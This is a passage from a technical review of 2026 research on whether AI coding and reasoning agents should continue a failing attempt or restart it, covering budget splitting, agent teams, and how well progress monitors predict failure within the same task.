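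The model assumes that contamination raises the error rate, so it can't show that this happens. The same formula can describe useful feedback. If reading about the failure lowered the error rate to 3 percent, the second attempt would succeed with probability 0.74, and the total chance of success would rise to 89 percent, making refining better than a cold restart.

Yang's evidence for a raised error rate comes from one company's coding agent, Verdent, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The agent solved 76.1 percent of problems at the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If every attempt at every problem had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would have solved 98.6 percent. Yang set p₁, the chance of success on each attempt after a failure, to 0.113 to match the observed 81.2 percent. With eight steps per attempt, this means the error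 rate per step rises from 3.4 to 23.9 percent after a failure. The match is exact, but any model with one adjustable number could be made to match a single figure.

Differences in task difficulty explain the same data equally well. Suppose Verdent always solves 73 percent of the problems and has an 11.3 percent chance per attempt on each of the others. It would then solve 76.1 percent on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three, even if no attempt were contaminated. In Yang's own comparison, the agents USEagent and OpenHands made fresh, uncontaminated attempts, and after five attempts they scored 35 to 37 points below the score expected from equal, independent chances. Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty but does not rule out the same cause for Verdent.

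Experiments that vary the context but keep the tasks fixed give better support for the idea. Verma's placebo lowered the success rate of small models, and in the work on self-conditioning, models did better when they saw less of their own history. Neither study measured how much the error rate rises when a frontier agent retries, and most of Verma's effect may come from repeated programs rather than new mistakes at each step.

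If the effect is real, it is a reason to restart even without a heavy tail. In Yang's model, no attempt lasts longer than T steps. As in Ord's constant-hazard model, an attempt that is still sound has better prospects than a new one, so restarting is worthwhile only after a failure. After a failure with ten steps left in the budget, the continuation value V is 0.35 and the restart value R is 0.60, entirely because the new attempt has a clean context. If the two error rates were equal, V and R would be equal too.

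## Controlled experiments: one long attempt or several short ones

In the repair experiments, a retry took a few hundred tokens. On a hard task, an agent can use millions, either in one long attempt or in several shorter ones. Several experiments from 2026 compare the two at equal or nearly equal budgets. Which works better depends on how much work an attempt needs before it can succeed and on what a long attempt retains from its earlier steps.

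### Dividing a fixed budget

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published one such comparison in June 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues). It tested three Claude Opus models and three GPT models on five benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks from each. TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics, with code) let the model work in an environment that keeps its files and other changes from one step to the next. HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) require only an answer.

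Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, with compaction when the context grew too long. The model could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. In one condition, the software only acknowledged each answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. A separate model stopped any attempt that gave at least three equivalent answers in a row. Every model made five attempts at each task in each condition.

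Submitting again helped on all five benchmarks. Averaged over the conditions with and without feedback, the share of attempts with at least one correct answer rose by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath and by 10 to 17 points on the others. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback and 9 without. The figures without feedback are on the high side because they count a correct answer even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

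Attempts that failed despite feedback mostly ended in repetition, with rates of 99 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, 92 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, 86 percent on FrontierMath and 61 percent on TerminalBench. So frontier models also return to answers already marked wrong. This looks like anchoring, but a fresh attempt might produce the same wrong answer, so the repetition alone doesn't show that a restart would help.

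McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed the recorded attempts, dividing a total of B tokens equally among k independent attempts. They counted a task as solved if any of the k attempts solved it. The long attempt could still resubmit, so the comparison is between refining within one attempt and restarting from scratch. The last column of the table gives the per-attempt budget at which ten attempts begin to win, which is the total budget divided by ten.

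| Benchmark | Total budget | One attempt | Ten attempts | Tokens per attempt when ten begin to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 2,300 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 22,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 0.5 to 1 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 0.9 to 1 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.3 to 3 million |

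An attempt at a question can reach an answer within a few thousand tokens, so ten attempts fit into a small budget. In a persistent environment, the agent has to read files, run programs and build on the results in every new attempt before it can succeed. If each attempt's budget is too small for this work, extra attempts are useless.

The large gains on the two question-answering benchmarks arise partly because ten attempts use more tokens than one, even when the total limit is the same. Without feedback, every HealthBench attempt ended in repetition before reaching its limit, and scores barely improved after the first 16,000 tokens. A single attempt with a limit of 10 million tokens therefore leaves most of them unused. Ten attempts start to score higher than one at about 23,000 tokens in total, which is better evidence that short attempts suit these questions than the size of the gains.

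Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks, although with six models per benchmark the trend is only descriptive. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts than with one. That result is based on just 12 problems, but Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. Newer models solve the tasks within their reach more consistently, so a second attempt has fewer failures to correct. They also solve harder tasks, and a tenth of the budget may be too little for those.

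### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Hasan and colleagues offer a model of why attempts need a minimum length. They split work on a mathematical proof into finding a workable strategy and carrying it out, and measure time in blocks of 200,000 output tokens. Let α be the chance of finding a first workable strategy in any block, if the attempt hasn't found one yet. Let ε(ℓ) be the chance of completing the proof within ℓ blocks, counting the block in which the strategy appeared. An attempt that finds its strategy in block k of K has K − k + 1 blocks to complete it, so its chance of success is

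s(K) = Σ α·(1 − α)^(k−1)·ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K.

A sum of this form is called a convolution. It adds up every way of dividing the K blocks between searching and completing.

If a model always completes a strategy in the block where it finds it, ε(1) is 1 and s(K) reduces to 1 − (1 − α)^K. Each block then has the same chance of success, α, however many have failed before it. Eight attempts of one block are therefore as likely to succeed as one attempt of eight blocks, and continuing is worth exactly as much as restarting.

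How the blocks are divided among attempts matters once strategies take longer to complete. Suppose a model completes half of its strategies within one block and 80 percent within two, and never completes the rest. With four blocks available, the chances of success are as follows.

| Division of four blocks | Strategies are rare (α = 0.05) | The first block always yields one (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
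| One attempt of 4 | 13.6% | 80% |
| Two attempts of 2 | 12.3% | 96% |
| Four attempts of 1 | 9.6% | 94% |

When strategies are rare, an attempt will probably find one at most once, and it then needs time to complete it. A strategy found in an attempt's last block has only a 50 percent chance of being completed. This limit applies to every block in four short attempts but only to the final block of one long attempt. When an attempt always finds a strategy immediately, any attempt still unfinished after two blocks is stuck with a strategy it can't carry out. The hazard, or the chance that a still unfinished attempt will finish in a given block, is 0.5 in the first block, 0.6 in the second and zero after that, so restarting after two blocks is right.

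Hasan and colleagues prove that if extra blocks make completion more likely, a single long attempt is best once strategies are rare enough. They also prove that attempts of one block are best when extra blocks never help and completion sometimes fails.

They then measured the two parts on 57 olympiad problems. To estimate how often a model solves a problem within one block, they gave it 24 one-block attempts. To isolate completion, they gave it a correct strategy sketch of at most 25 words and let it work for up to eight blocks, three times per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs, and a panel of olympiad medallists agreed with its grades on 48 of 50.

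With a sketch, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs in the first block and 168 within eight blocks, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 and 153. So when GPT-5.5 fails in a block, it has usually not found a strategy, whereas Opus may have one and need longer to turn it into a proof. Forecasts of how many proofs the models would complete in long attempts without a sketch are consistent with this. A constant-hazard forecast was off by about 2 proofs out of 171 for GPT-5.5 and about 7 for Opus. Including the measured completion times reduced the error for Opus to about 3.

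Hasan and colleagues also compared spending one more block on an unfinished attempt with spending it on a new one. The table shows how many more proofs, out of 171, each policy would have found on average if it had made the better choice for every problem. The last policy uses the discovery and execution model to choose.

| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Choose by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
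| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Restarting was clearly better only for Muse, a model from Meta. For the other three models, the two fixed policies differ by about one proof, which is too small a difference to show which is better with three trials per problem. The comparison also covers only the next block, which disadvantages restarts for a model such as Opus that often needs more than one block to complete a proof.

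A robustness check by Hasan and colleagues suggests that Muse differs because it has more trouble using a correct sketch in an old session. When an attempt had failed after three blocks, they gave the model a correct sketch, either in the old session or at the start of a new one, and one more block to use it. Muse solved 17 of 71 in the old session and 34 of 71 in a new one. Opus solved 20 of 48 either way, GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 either way, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 of 45 in the old session and 30 of 45 in a new one.

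The failed work in the context therefore halved Muse's success rate, which is consistent with anchoring, and made almost no difference to the others. This is the closest frontier-model equivalent of Verma's placebo, which reduced small models' success rates. But a correct hint may itself pull a model away from its old approach, so failed work could do more harm to an agent that has to find the new idea without a hint.

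### Unfinished reasoning and finished answers

Two further experiments seem to contradict each other about whether continuing beats starting again. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) interrupted two small open models partway through their reasoning on 89 mathematics problems. After t tokens, Bulut had the model continue from the same point four separate times, each with 1,024 more reasoning tokens, and compared its success rate with that of fresh attempts given t + 1,024 tokens. Continuing had the higher success rate in all nine cases where this total fell within the range of budgets Bulut had tested for fresh attempts, by a median of 31 percentage points.

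The comparison favoured restarts by giving fresh attempts back the t tokens already used. But it also favoured continuing, because Bulut chose the nine cases for which continuations from the last interruption point had already succeeded repeatedly. All nine come from one model with 3 billion parameters, Ministral-3. They show that a promising attempt is worth keeping, but they don't show that a stuck attempt is worth keeping.

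Even in these cases, the old reasoning mostly saved tokens. Bulut examined 13 such cases, including four where the matching budget lay outside the tested range. In 11 of the 13, fresh attempts with enough tokens succeeded at least 75 percent of the time. Only one of the 178 combinations of problem and model met Bulut's criteria for reasoning that a fresh attempt couldn't replace.

In Bulut's fresh attempts, the minimum budget also depends on the model. On problems that weren't solved almost immediately, the share that Ministral-3 solved from scratch rose from 0 to 79 percent as the budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, while Gemma-4 E4B's share stayed at 10 to 12 percent. Longer attempts would help Ministral-3, but Gemma-4 E4B needs something other than a restart or more tokens within this range.

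Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that starting again worked better than working from earlier solutions when the number of solutions was the same. They tested Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 30 competition mathematics questions and 167 programming problems. In the parallel condition, a model wrote several independent solutions, and a majority vote or a set of tests picked one. In the sequential condition, it wrote up to eight solutions in turn, each after reading the previous one or all the earlier ones.

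The researchers tested three explanations for the parallel condition's advantage. The first was the use of a vote or tests to select a solution, but applying the same selection to the sequential solutions didn't close the gap. The second was that longer context reduced accuracy, but with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed at 61 to 63 percent. The third was variety, which did differ between the conditions. Sequential solutions resembled each other more closely, and some repeated the earlier program word for word.

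Gemini 2.5 Flash also reasoned less when its context contained earlier solutions, averaging under 2,000 reasoning tokens by the end of a long sequence. Gu and colleagues treat this as a symptom of too little exploration. It also means the comparison matched the number of solutions but not the amount of reasoning, which may explain part of the gap.

Better feedback largely removed the difference. When the sequential condition included the errors from all the hidden tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model caught up with parallel sampling, though the 7-billion-parameter one didn't. An agent in real use would rarely have such complete test results.

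The two experiments gave models different starting points. Bulut's models resumed reasoning that had not yet produced an answer, so they kept their intermediate work and had no answer to copy. Gu and colleagues' models had already given an answer, and the next round usually included it without the reasoning behind it. The models could therefore anchor on the earlier answer, but they had lost most of the work that makes continuing worthwhile. The two results are compatible. An unfinished attempt that is making progress should usually continue, but a finished wrong answer is a poor starting point unless a checker can explain what is wrong with it.

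Hasan and colleagues' long attempts fall between these two designs because the models criticised and revised finished proofs, but within one continuous session. Continuing worked well there for Opus and GPT-5.4. Gu and colleagues finished their work before September 2025, so the newer models may also be less prone to copying.

### Attempts that share their findings

Cold restarts keep attempts independent, but each attempt has to rediscover what others have already learned. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared agents working alone with a compromise, teams whose members posted notes in a shared forum. The agents, based on the model Qwen3.8-27B, were given 12 long tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics processors or writing computer-checked proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer rated its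 submissions.

When 100 agents were split into ten teams of ten, the best team beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and its score was 27 percent higher on average. Ten teams of ten also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the two were compared, by 8 to 30 percent.

They explain this with the average and the spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent samples is

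μ + σ·a_N,

where a_N is the expected largest of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100, and for large N it grows roughly as √(2 ln N). On one machine-learning task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92.1. The actual advantage of the teams was slightly larger, at 17 percent instead of 13. A single team of 100 gets no second draw, so its expected score is just its mean.

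The formula predicted the right winner on 9 of the 12 tasks. It fails when scores are far from a bell curve, for instance because many agents fail outright or reach the maximum.

The same reasoning applies to dividing one agent's time. Shorter attempts allow more tries but may lower the average score. On the machine-learning task, agents averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. If the spread is about 11.8 in both cases, the better of two 6-hour agents should score about 52.0 + 0.56 × 11.8 = 58.6, well above one 12-hour agent. In actual runs on this task, several 6-hour agents also did better than fewer 12-hour ones, but no other task has this comparison. Splitting helps less when scores vary little. Extra runs of the stronger model GPT-5.6-sol added little because its scores were consistently high, which may also be why newer models gain less from splitting in the AI Security Institute's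 experiment.

A team that shared solutions did better than independent agents with the same total time on 8 of the 12 tasks. On the machine-learning task, one team of ten averaged 79.0, whereas the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. But teammates also copied each other quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Wang and colleagues suggest that such copying helps a small team but makes a large one settle on a single approach, much as a failed answer in the context narrows a single agent's search.

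Agents that make their attempts one after another can also pass findings from each attempt to the next. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The attempts were either independent or linked, with each linked attempt after the first receiving a summary of the previous one. Since every attempt began in a fresh copy of the environment, the linked attempts were close to warm restarts. The table gives the average share of tasks solved.

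| Method | No test results available | Test results available |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts linked by summaries | 69.3% | 87.1% |

When test results were available, linked attempts did better for all three models. In this setting, the summaries included the results, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. Without test results, independent attempts did better, but the final answer was also chosen differently. The model picked one of the independent attempts, whereas the last linked attempt was always submitted. Writing the summaries also took model calls beyond the five attempts, so the budgets were not exactly equal.

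The budget can also go into revising the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and memory around the model. On Terminal-Bench, this never beat the better of the two methods in the table. Agents that revised the harness between attempts solved 71.8 percent of tasks without test results, more than linked attempts but slightly less than independent ones. With test results they solved 85.6 percent, slightly less than linked attempts. A harness tuned on 45 tasks brought no average gain on 34 new ones. Revising the harness worked much better in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its own tools, skills and memory raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5 within the same number of actions. What the agent learned about the rules early in a game could help it for the rest of that game.

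The result of an equal-budget comparison can also depend on how the final answer is chosen. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 problems and then judge which was best. The models scored 8.6 points lower on average than with a single attempt, despite a limit four times as high. The judging step often returned no usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Choosing by the example tests in the problem statement raised the gain to 6.8. The programs were the same each time, so the original loss came from the selection step rather than the extra attempts.

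Yang and colleagues also tested agents on app workflows, where actions changed the environment and the agent couldn't go back, so their protocols never restarted an attempt. One protocol had the model review its own progress after every two steps, which reduced the number of workflows that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed from 78 to 55 out of 160.

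## Recorded runs: can a failing attempt be recognised in time?

An agent can't know its continuation value V or restart value R while it works, so a restart rule usually relies on a monitor, a program that reads the attempt so far and scores its chance of success. Researchers can test monitors on recorded runs without running the agent again. They cut each record at a fixed point, give the monitor only the part before the cut, and compare its scores with the known outcomes.

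The usual measure of a monitor is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. Recent monitors for agents often report values between 0.85 and 0.94. But nearly all of these comparisons are between runs at different tasks, so a monitor can score well just by detecting which tasks are hard.

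### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, use two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites, to illustrate the problem. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a monitor ignores what happens in each run and scores every run by its task's success rate. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the success is from the easy task and the failure is from the hard one, so the monitor ranks them correctly. In 18, both runs are from the same task, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The monitor ranks the remaining pair wrongly. Its AUC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90 across both tasks, but 0.50 within either task, because all runs of the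 same task get the same score.

In a large collection, hardly any pairs come from the same task. If w is the share that do, then

pooled AUC = w × (within-task AUC) + (1 − w) × (AUC across tasks).

For 500 tasks with ten runs each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that comparisons between runs of the same task had a weight (w) of only about 0.0007 in the pooled AUC. If a monitor improved from guessing to perfect judgement within every task, but ranked runs across tasks as before, its pooled AUC would rise by only about 0.0003.

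Recognising hard tasks is useful for deciding which tasks to attempt, but it doesn't help much with restarts, because the new attempt faces the same task with less budget. A restart rule needs a high within-task AUC, which compares successes and failures by the same agent on the same task.

### What the first 20,000 tokens reveal

Srinivasan and colleagues studied whether a failing attempt can be recognised in time, using 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents working on real repository issues. The runs come from four settings, each combining a model with an agent program. The main setting has 67,074 runs on 6,306 tasks by Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands, an open-source agent program. The researchers tested seven cut-off points from 5,000 to 60,000 tokens and focused on 20,000, when nearly all runs are still going. By then, the agent has run a test in 88 percent of the main setting's runs and edited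 code in 33 percent.

At 20,000 tokens, the within-task AUC was close to 0.50 in all four settings. The simplest monitor counted actions and events, such as files inspected, repeated commands and errors. A monitor trained on all runs together may learn mainly to recognise hard tasks, so Srinivasan and colleagues trained another only on differences between successes and failures at the same task. It also scored 0.50, on 38,447 pairs from the main setting. A small language model fine-tuned to read the transcript averaged 0.50 on 32,406 runs, with a 95 percent interval of 0.48 to 0.51. The monitors did no better on tasks that the agent usually solved, where an avoidable early slip might have been easier to spot.

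Later cut-offs gave slightly better results. In the main setting, the within-task AUC rose to 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000, but only 23 percent of runs were still going at 60,000. Even at the end of a run, the share of the correct patch that the agent's edits overlapped gave an AUC of only 0.62. The success rate of other attempts at the same task gave a pooled AUC of 0.97 without any information about the run.

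Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found values near 0.50 for Qwen3-Coder, but they used the same 67,074 runs, so this is not independent confirmation. Monitors did better on some of their other data. On 80,036 runs by older Llama 3 models, the within-task AUC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. In a collection of runs by 17 models, the AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. If this pattern holds, failing attempts will become harder to recognise as models improve, though the models differ in more than ability.

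They also found a flaw in how some monitors had been tested. Each run was cut at 25 percent of its final length, so the length of the part shown reveals the length of the whole run, which a monitor can't know while the run is going on. One monitor scored 0.63 with this cut, but only 0.57 with a cut that showed a similar number of turns and didn't depend on the final length.

A model's internal activations might contain information that its visible behaviour doesn't show. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of three small models as they played a crafting game and shopped on a simulated website. After a single round of the crafting game, the classifier for a 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.86. Stopping the runs it flagged saved up to 60 percent of the generated tokens when the target was to keep 90 percent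 of the successful runs.

That AUC is pooled across tasks, so it could partly reflect task difficulty. The activations could indicate how hard a new task was even though no task appeared in both the training and the test data. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar classifiers on two larger coding models, the within-task AUC averaged 0.51, and their test on one of the models could rule out a value above about 0.55. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the models and tasks differ. Ruan, Huang and colleagues also didn't test restarts, and saving tokens on runs that would fail doesn't show that another attempt at the same task would succeed.

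### Replaying restarts under a shared budget

Srinivasan and colleagues then tested restart rules by replay, capping each run and its replacement at a combined 75,000 tokens. Their learned rule replaced every run whose score at 20,000 tokens was below the median. A random rule replaced the same share of runs regardless of score. The table gives the percentage of starting attempts that ended in a solved task.

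| Setting | Always continue | Learned restarts | Random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder (main) | 46.2 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1 | 35.8 | 36.4 |

Continuing the attempt worked best in every setting. The learned restart rule did better than the random one with Qwen3.5 but slightly worse in the other two settings. Its advantage with Qwen3.5 seems odd at first, because the monitor can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

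A stopping rule can do better than random stopping without distinguishing between attempts at the same task. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all attempts are at an easy task, where continuing succeeds 90 percent of the time and a replacement 60 percent. The other half are at a hard task, where the figures are 10 and 5 percent. Stopping every attempt at the hard task and none at the easy one gives an overall success rate of 47.5 percent. Stopping half of the attempts at random gives 41.25 percent, which is 6.25 points lower, because it also interrupts attempts at the easy task. Both rules do worse than never stopping, which gives 50 percent.

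Srinivasan and colleagues separated the two effects exactly. Let C_i be 1 if attempt i would succeed within the cap and 0 otherwise, and let G_i be the average success of its possible replacements. Stopping the attempt changes the expected result by v_i = G_i − C_i. Let D_i be the learned rule's probability of stopping the attempt minus the random rule's. The difference between the rules' solve rates is then the sum of two terms:

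choice of task = Σ_t (n_t/N)·D̄_t·v̄_t

choice of attempt = (1/N)·Σ_i (D_i − D̄_t)·(v_i − v̄_t)

Here N is the number of starting attempts, n_t is the number of attempts at task t still running at 20,000 tokens, and a bar means the average over those running attempts. The choice of attempt is positive only if the rule stops the less promising attempts at a given task.

| Setting | Learned minus random | From choice of task | From choice of attempt |
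|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder (main) | −0.46 points | −0.49 | +0.04 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | +1.98 | +1.75 | +0.24 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | +0.77 | +0.88 | −0.11 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | −0.66 | −0.70 | +0.04 |

In every setting, most of the difference comes from which tasks had their attempts stopped. The learned rule stopped more attempts at hard tasks, so it ended fewer attempts that would have succeeded, but it also produced fewer successful replacements. The first effect was larger with Qwen3.5, and the second was larger in the other two settings.

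A different threshold or cap wouldn't have made restarting worthwhile. Srinivasan and colleagues tried 224 combinations of setting, cap, threshold and rule, including thresholds that stopped only the lowest-scoring 2 percent of runs. In 216 of them, continuing was at least as good as restarting on both solve rate and average token use, and better on at least one. Seven were ties, and in the last, restarting raised the solve rate by 0.003 points but used 376 more tokens per attempt. Without information about which attempts are bad, a restart replaces an attempt with one of the same expected quality that has 20,000 fewer tokens to finish in. Continuing also did better in Bulut's mathematics experiment.

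The replay covers only one cold restart, at 20,000 tokens. It also counts each transcript token only once, ignoring rereading, so it understates how many tokens long runs use. All the agents ran on open-weight models, and most of the tasks were in Python.

### Why an accurate alarm can still do harm

Even a monitor that recognises failures well can lower the success rate. For a cold restart, the change in the success rate is

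P(alarm) × R − P(alarm and the attempt would have succeeded),

where R is the average chance that a replacement succeeds after an alarm. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed and the monitor judges 90 percent of both the successes and the failures correctly. It then raises an alarm on half of all attempts, including 5 percent of the total that would have succeeded. The change is 0.5 × R − 0.05, which is a loss of 5 points if R is 0 and a gain of 35 points if R is 0.8. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give the same range for a monitor with 90 percent accuracy. A monitor that mostly recognises hard tasks raises its alarms where R is lowest.

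In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a model that judged attempts in progress had an AUC of 0.94 on recorded data. When it intervened in live runs, one agent's success rate fell by 26 points and another's barely changed. The interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded. They brought a small gain of 2.8 points on a benchmark where most runs fail, so there were fewer successful runs to disrupt.

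Small trials of restarts can be misleading too. Jain and Vedam recorded 194 runs on 19 tasks from SymPy, a mathematics library, and tested the agent's code after every action. Restarting after 16 model calls seemed to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 percentage points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt. For a second model, restarting lowered the rate by 42.29 points. They also compared restarting with continuing at six decision times, for each task with an unfinished attempt. None of the 103 comparisons had enough runs to decide between the two by their strict statistical standard.

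Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how good a monitor would have to be to increase the number of tasks solved. They replayed 250 tasks, using a program that divided a fixed number of tokens among them according to each one's estimated chance of success. Adding a monitor that stopped attempts after five turns helped only if its within-task AUC was at least about 0.84 with 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

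Choosing tasks well brought much larger gains. With 2 million tokens for 500 tasks, a program given data on how often another model had solved each task solved 162, while one that gave each task a turn solved 53. The first program was also given each task's average token use in advance, so a real system would gain less. The choice of agent program matters too. Without a cap, SWE-agent solved 47 percent of the tasks common to Srinivasan and colleagues' two Qwen3.5 settings and OpenHands solved 33 percent, a difference several times larger than the learned rule's best gain over random restarts.

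### Measuring the continuation value

Some attempts at a task may be more promising than others even when monitors detect little difference in the transcripts. Shen and colleagues tested this by measuring V directly. They rebuilt failed runs at chosen steps and let the agent continue many times from each.

The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks, eight times each, and all the failed runs in the study come from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times. The study leaves out tasks the agent never solved because a failing run at one has no chance of success to lose. It also excludes runs whose recorded outputs could not all be reproduced when the run was rebuilt. This removed about a quarter of the runs, mostly because commands printed values that change each time, and left 47 failed runs.

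For each run, Shen and colleagues first made eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and from every tenth step after that. Where V fell sharply between two of these points, they tested steps in between until they located the fall. They then raised the number of continuations on either side of the largest fall to 32. They also looked for the point of no return, the earliest step from which V stays below 0.15 with 95 percent confidence. They needed an average of 331 continuations per run.

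### Where failed runs lose their chance

The decisive step, where V falls most, came at a median of 28 percent of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. Decisive steps were usually ordinary actions, and 81 percent of them only read something. The point of no return came a median of 6 steps after the decisive step.

In one run, an agent was trying to fix a spacing fault in Matplotlib, a plotting library. At step 5 it was reading the relevant code, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6 it committed to the wrong diagnosis that the fault was in a different class, and searched for that class. The search itself was harmless, but none of the 32 continuations from step 6 succeeded.

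Such a run resembles a backtracking search that makes a bad choice near the top of its tree. The agent could have dropped the diagnosis at any time, but almost never did. Sudden losses were less common, however. In 17 runs, a single drop in the chance of success accounted for at least half of the total loss, while in the other 30 the chance fell over many steps. Because the study includes only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover from an early mistake.

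The limited budget also explains part of the loss, because V can fall simply as the remaining steps run out. When Shen and colleagues gave the agent a full 100 steps from each point in ten of the runs, the decisive step moved later in four of them.

They also asked four OpenAI models to read each complete run and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. This comparison is harsh, because even the full measuring procedure identified the exact step only 28 percent of the time in simulations. The values of V at the marked steps are better evidence. V didn't fall at all at 64 of the 95 different steps the models marked. The two GPT-6 judges also each marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A person who labelled some of the same runs did little better. Ten of the steps that person marked were measured, and V didn't fall at five of them. The models and the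 person had all read the whole run, whereas a live monitor sees only its beginning.

### Restarting at the measured point

Shen and colleagues defined the restart point as the first step at which the restart value R exceeds V by at least 0.10. Restarting there would raise the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, compared with 0.53 for restarting at the point of no return. Restarting at the steps the judges marked would lower the rate by 0.03 to 0.08, and restarting every run at step 10 would lower it by 0.07.

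The calculation favours the measured restart point. Only failed runs had measured values, so Shen and colleagues assumed that a rule based on V would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. They did not make this assumption for the fixed rule, and they penalised the judges for successful runs in which the judges had found mistakes.

They then ran 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs with a restart point. Of these, 39 percent succeeded, compared with a prediction of 45 percent and an average continuation value of 26 percent. But in 13 of the 30 runs the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything, so restarting was the same as continuing. Those runs had a restart point only because the two estimates of the same probability differed by chance.

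| Restart point | Runs | Continuation value | Predicted success | Restarts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 13 | 27% | 45% | 27 of 104 (26%) |
| A later step | 17 | 25% | 45% | 66 of 136 (49%) |

Where the agent had done some work, fresh attempts succeeded about twice as often as continuations. The 25 percent success rate for continuing may be slightly too low, since these points were selected partly for their low estimates of V. Restarting clearly helped in one scikit-learn run, where no continuation from step 19 succeeded but seven of eight fresh attempts did. It didn't help in one run on the Requests library, where V had fallen to 0.08 and all eight fresh attempts failed too.

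Restarts were worth less for a second agent, which used the weaker model Qwen3.5-9B and solved 34 percent of its runs. The calculated gain at the restart point was 0.05. Nearly half of this agent's ordinary runs hit the 100-step limit, and 58 percent of its continuations ran out of steps, more than the study's own checks allowed. Its V therefore reflects a shortage of steps as much as mistakes in the attempt, so the calculated gain is weak evidence about the value of restarting.

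### Why both results can hold

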